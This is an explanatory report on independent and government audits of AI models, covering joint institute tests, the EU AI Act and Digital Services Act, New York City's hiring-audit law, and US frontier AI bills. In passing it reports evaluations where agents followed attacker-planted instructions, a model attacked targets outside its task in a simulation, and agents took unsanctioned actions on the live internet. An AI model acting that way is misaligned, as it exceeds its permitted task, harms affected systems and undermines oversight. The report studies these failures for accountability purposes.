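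Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They suggest that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control, since India was not a member and Kenya had little control over the scoring, but they don't claim that the lack of control caused the errors. The second test is evidence against such a link, because the automated scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan co-led the test and ran models itself.

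They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately. An institute could then check the lead's results as well as contribute to them. This would also cost more, and joint tests exist partly so that each country doesn't have to build everything itself.

### What this means for the public as auditor

The public has little control over most "public" testing. At DEF CON and on Chatbot Arena, ordinary people did much of the work, but organisers and companies decided which models they could test and which results to publish.

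A researcher with a paid account can choose the question and publish without approval, but the company still controls the account. METR's work at Anthropic would probably count as partly independent under the rules of Adan and colleagues, because METR largely controls its conclusions but Anthropic can end its access.

A fuller public audit would require an organisation to act for the public over several years, with its own funds and staff and a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw. The public would also need a way to influence what the organisation tests. Otherwise, it might be independent of the labs and still overlook harms to people its staff never meet.

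### How many people can do the work

The number of outside evaluators is hard to compare with the number of lab staff. As a rough guide, the report on the third joint test has about 70 authors from nine institutes, ranging from 3 at Japan's to 14 at Australia's. Some may have spent only a few days on it, and the institutes also employ people who aren't listed as authors. METR and Apollo have each assigned six people to embedded work at a lab.

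The companies disclose even less about their own staff. Of the 13 in the index, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organisation chart for the teams behind their main model. The disclosures therefore don't show how many people at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google test models for safety. Even an exact ratio of outside testers to lab testers would need careful interpretation, because outsiders divide their time between several labs, and lab staff may spend much of theirs fixing the faults they find.

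### Why support for audits is not evidence that they work

Outside audits have many supporters, including the hundreds of people who signed the open letters on safe harbours and embedded evaluators. The signatories chose to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of experts support such audits.

A survey with a random sample would solve that problem, but the answers would still depend on the wording. Someone who agrees that "independent experts should test AI before its release" might not agree that a release should wait six months for them to finish, or that taxpayers should fund the work. "Independent" could also mean a consulting firm that the lab pays, a nonprofit or a government institute, and people could support one of these and distrust another.

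A survey about AI audits measures only what people want, even if the question is well worded and everyone gives the same answer. Gujarat required outside pollution audits, but auditors often filed false reports when the factories paid them. Few survey respondents have seen how an AI audit works, and experts who have may earn their living from audits. Public support can help evaluators get money and legal powers. To find out whether their audits work, researchers need to test auditors on models with known faults or check whether companies fix the problems auditors report.

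## Audits by governments and audits required by law

Governments can test AI models themselves or pass laws that make companies hire an auditor. They can fund their own testers for years and force companies to cooperate. The British and American institutes that test frontier models have the money and the staff but depend on the labs' consent.

### Institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British government's science and technology department, and CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce. Neither is a regulator. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute works on similar terms. Neither country's law requires a lab to sign such an agreement or to share a particular model.

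Labs have reasons to agree to government testing. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that few private evaluators have, and a company that sells to governments wants to be on good terms with them. But a government institute that wants access to a lab's next model has the same reason as METR or Apollo Research to avoid annoying the lab.

No law obliges either institute to publish its results. When the British institute released its first findings in May 2024, it identified the five models by colour instead of name, much as the DEF CON organisers had concealed which model was which. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports on named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Outsiders cannot tell how many other tests the institutes have run without publishing a report.

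An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents running on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The US commerce secretary used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but a government, like a lab, can have a stake in the result, so a reader might want another country's institute to repeat the test.

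The British institute's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra is a good example of what labs will let a government see. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version and switched off its filters against hacking. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task in a simulation without being asked to, several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. An ordinary customer could not have run this test. The result is a poor guide to how often the released product would do the same, because customers get the model with the filters on. The report also came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late to inform the first customers.

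Tests by a public body can also do harm. In the British institute's runs in July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI and the contractor Irregular had similar failures that year. Moving dangerous tests from companies to a government would therefore not by itself make them safer, and public auditors need the same precautions as private ones.

### What the European Commission can demand

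The European Commission can audit general-purpose AI models without an invitation from their developers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for these models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide danger, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation of such a danger by issuing a formal warning.

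The company must then give access through its API or by other technical means, including source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models but does not require it to evaluate any particular one, before or after release. The article that creates this power does not require the Commission to publish the results.

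Regular outside testing in the EU depends more on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test any model that could pose the most serious risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are so few evaluators, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

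The company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give some outside evaluators a form of safe harbour and free access to the most capable versions of their models, raw chains of thought and versions with few safeguards. The AI Office receives the evaluators' reports. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it would help assess or reduce the risks.

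### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has the clearest record of what happens when a law makes private companies buy audits of their algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that screens applicants with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity:

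impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could meet the audit requirement by publishing that number, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

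In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that they could find.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters make the final decision. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

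Employers also had little reason to interpret the law strictly. A rejected applicant could use a bad result in a discrimination case, while the fine for a first violation was at most $500. An employer that expected a low ratio might therefore have preferred not to disclose it.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints to enforce the law. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so few know to complain. The helpline also failed to route three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools correctly.

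The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible cases. As in Gujarat, a second review of the same evidence produced a very different result. This time the regulator had failed, so a law that improves the auditors may still achieve little without competent enforcement.

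### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to decide that the rules don't apply to them. The Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it is clear which companies must be audited. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance.

The company still picks its auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. No auditor may serve for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic would be hard to fit within rules like these.

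The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifying why it won't. It must also publish the audit. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. These firms know how to check whether a company followed a procedure but have less experience judging whether a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers. The Commission doesn't have to accept their opinion and can investigate a platform itself.

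The Act also lets researchers request a platform's internal data to study serious risks. A national regulator decides whether they qualify. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The platform can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose an alternative. Platforms must also give researchers access to public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

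The AI Act gives independent researchers no similar right to examine a closed model, so they must still ask the company.

### The new American rules compared

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new Illinois audits with those under the Digital Services Act. It describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. So far, only Illinois requires independent audits among the three states with frontier AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

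The other two states are California, whose main frontier law is SB 53, and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states require developers to publish safety plans and update them every year. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its plan.

Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring a national bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committees on 23 July 2026 and lists no later action. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee,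 according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

In the table, "frontier model" means a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because it would add a licensed verifier for the largest developers.

| Rule | Who must be audited | Who picks and pays | Guaranteed access | What is published | After a bad result |
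|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Possible fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The audited company may pay | None | Criteria for verifiers; a register of auditors | No set consequence; courts may consider an audit |
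| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit | None | The developer's own safety plan | No audit |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Possible fine of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer picks a licensed verifier | The same, promptly and unredacted | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | A written response within 14 days; possibly an emergency order |
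| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | The company | No legal right | No legal duty | No legal penalty |

The definitions leave gaps. Illinois exempts a start-up that has spent $2 billion on training but sold very little, no matter how capable its model is. The federal bill would cover that start-up once its sales over three years passed $50 million. A company that used its models only internally and sold nothing would be exempt from both audits, although internal models can be as dangerous as released ones.

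Illinois has avoided New York City's worst problem. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of filers. Anyone can then compare the list with the published audits to see whose are missing. A developer could still fail to file, but so few companies train models this large that its absence would be easy to notice.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

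Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor reports whether the developer substantially met the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer writes the framework and sets the danger thresholds in it. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards only for a model that could guide a novice through every step of building a biological weapon. The company could pass the audit without adding those safeguards to a model that helped with most of the steps.

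This kind of audit can still expose a company that publishes an impressive plan and ignores it. It also suits auditors, because checking a written commitment against records leaves much less room for judgement.

The first tier of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) works in nearly the same way, except that the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have the harder task of judging whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

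The result depends heavily on the verifier's judgement. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the verifier puts the chance of the disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, and a developer free to choose its verifier would have good reason to look for an optimistic one.

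The bill limits this freedom through licensing. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Department of Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as researchers in Gujarat re-measured the factories' pollution. Unlike the Gujarat reform, however, the bill would not have the department assign verifiers to developers.

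Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove that their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, a small nonprofit might not take the work, since one successful claim could bankrupt it. But with this immunity, a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

### California's rules for the auditors

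According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a California state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Companies may pay these organisations market rates to assess them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency could remove an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

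*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first state framework of its kind. However, the law states that no developer has to hire a verifier. A company might still hire one because, if someone later sues over harm from its model, the court can consider the audit, although the audit would not decide the case.

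The companion law is stricter towards auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses this term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for a paper would probably not have to register. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove auditors from the register.

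California's legislators weakened AB 1405's rules on auditors changing jobs before they passed it. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. Its general ban on interests that could impair independence might cover some of the company's recent employees. But an auditor could apparently start work at the lab the week after signing a favourable report, so the final version does little about auditors who hope for a job there.

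### What auditors may see and say

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but it is less certain whether a joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture would. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety but does not need a licence.

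The auditor gets all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The wording does not specifically mention staff interviews or a right to test models. The federal bill also names personnel and systems. Access to personnel matters because the Hugging Face investigators relied partly on conversations with OpenAI's researchers. Goyal and colleagues argue that standards should match an auditor's access, data and computing power to the purpose of the audit. None of these American texts specifies a number of queries or an amount of computing power.

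Both the Illinois law and the federal bill let developers impose security rules on compliance auditors, such as banning them from copying documents or requiring them to read documents on the premises. In Illinois, the developer also redacts the report. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted report. The Illinois law gives the auditor no procedure for objecting to the redactions, so an auditor doing a legally required audit could have weaker publication rights than METR has under its voluntary contract with Anthropic.

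A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have a stronger position. It would report at least once every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit the government's copy. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access. If federal or state officials thought a redaction in the public version was excessive, they could ask the Department of Commerce to review it, which would have 30 days to decide.

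The whistleblower section of the Illinois law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside auditors. An employee in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed might therefore have no protection under this section for what they told an auditor.

### What follows a bad result

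An unfavorable audit in Illinois does not stop a release. The attorney general could use it as evidence that the developer broke its own framework and ask a court for a fine. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Bad publicity might hurt the developer more than the fine, especially if customers or insurers start to read the audits.

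Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

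This power might make some verifiers more cautious about reporting a danger. A verifier who triggers a suspension and turns out to be wrong may have cost a client billions of dollars, and other developers will remember it when they choose a verifier. Letting the government assign verifiers would reduce this problem.

The federal bill would also require developers to report more incidents than California or Illinois does. California's definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. Illinois likewise counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of recognising it. Auditors could use such reports to decide where to look, though the bill would keep them confidential.

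### State audits and federal law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own new audit, transparency and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets. A single national audit would spare developers from paying several auditors to check the same thing. But states could not step in with their own requirements if the Department of Commerce licensed weak verifiers or enforced the rules as passively as New York City did.

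Illinois lets developers comply through a federal scheme instead of the state's if the federal audits are at least as strict. The federal bill has no such condition, so it could replace the Illinois audits even if the federal ones were weaker in practice.

The federal compliance audits would begin about a year after the bill became law. The verifiers would start later, because the Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. If Congress passes nothing, the first audits of frontier developers required by any American state will begin in Illinois in 2028.
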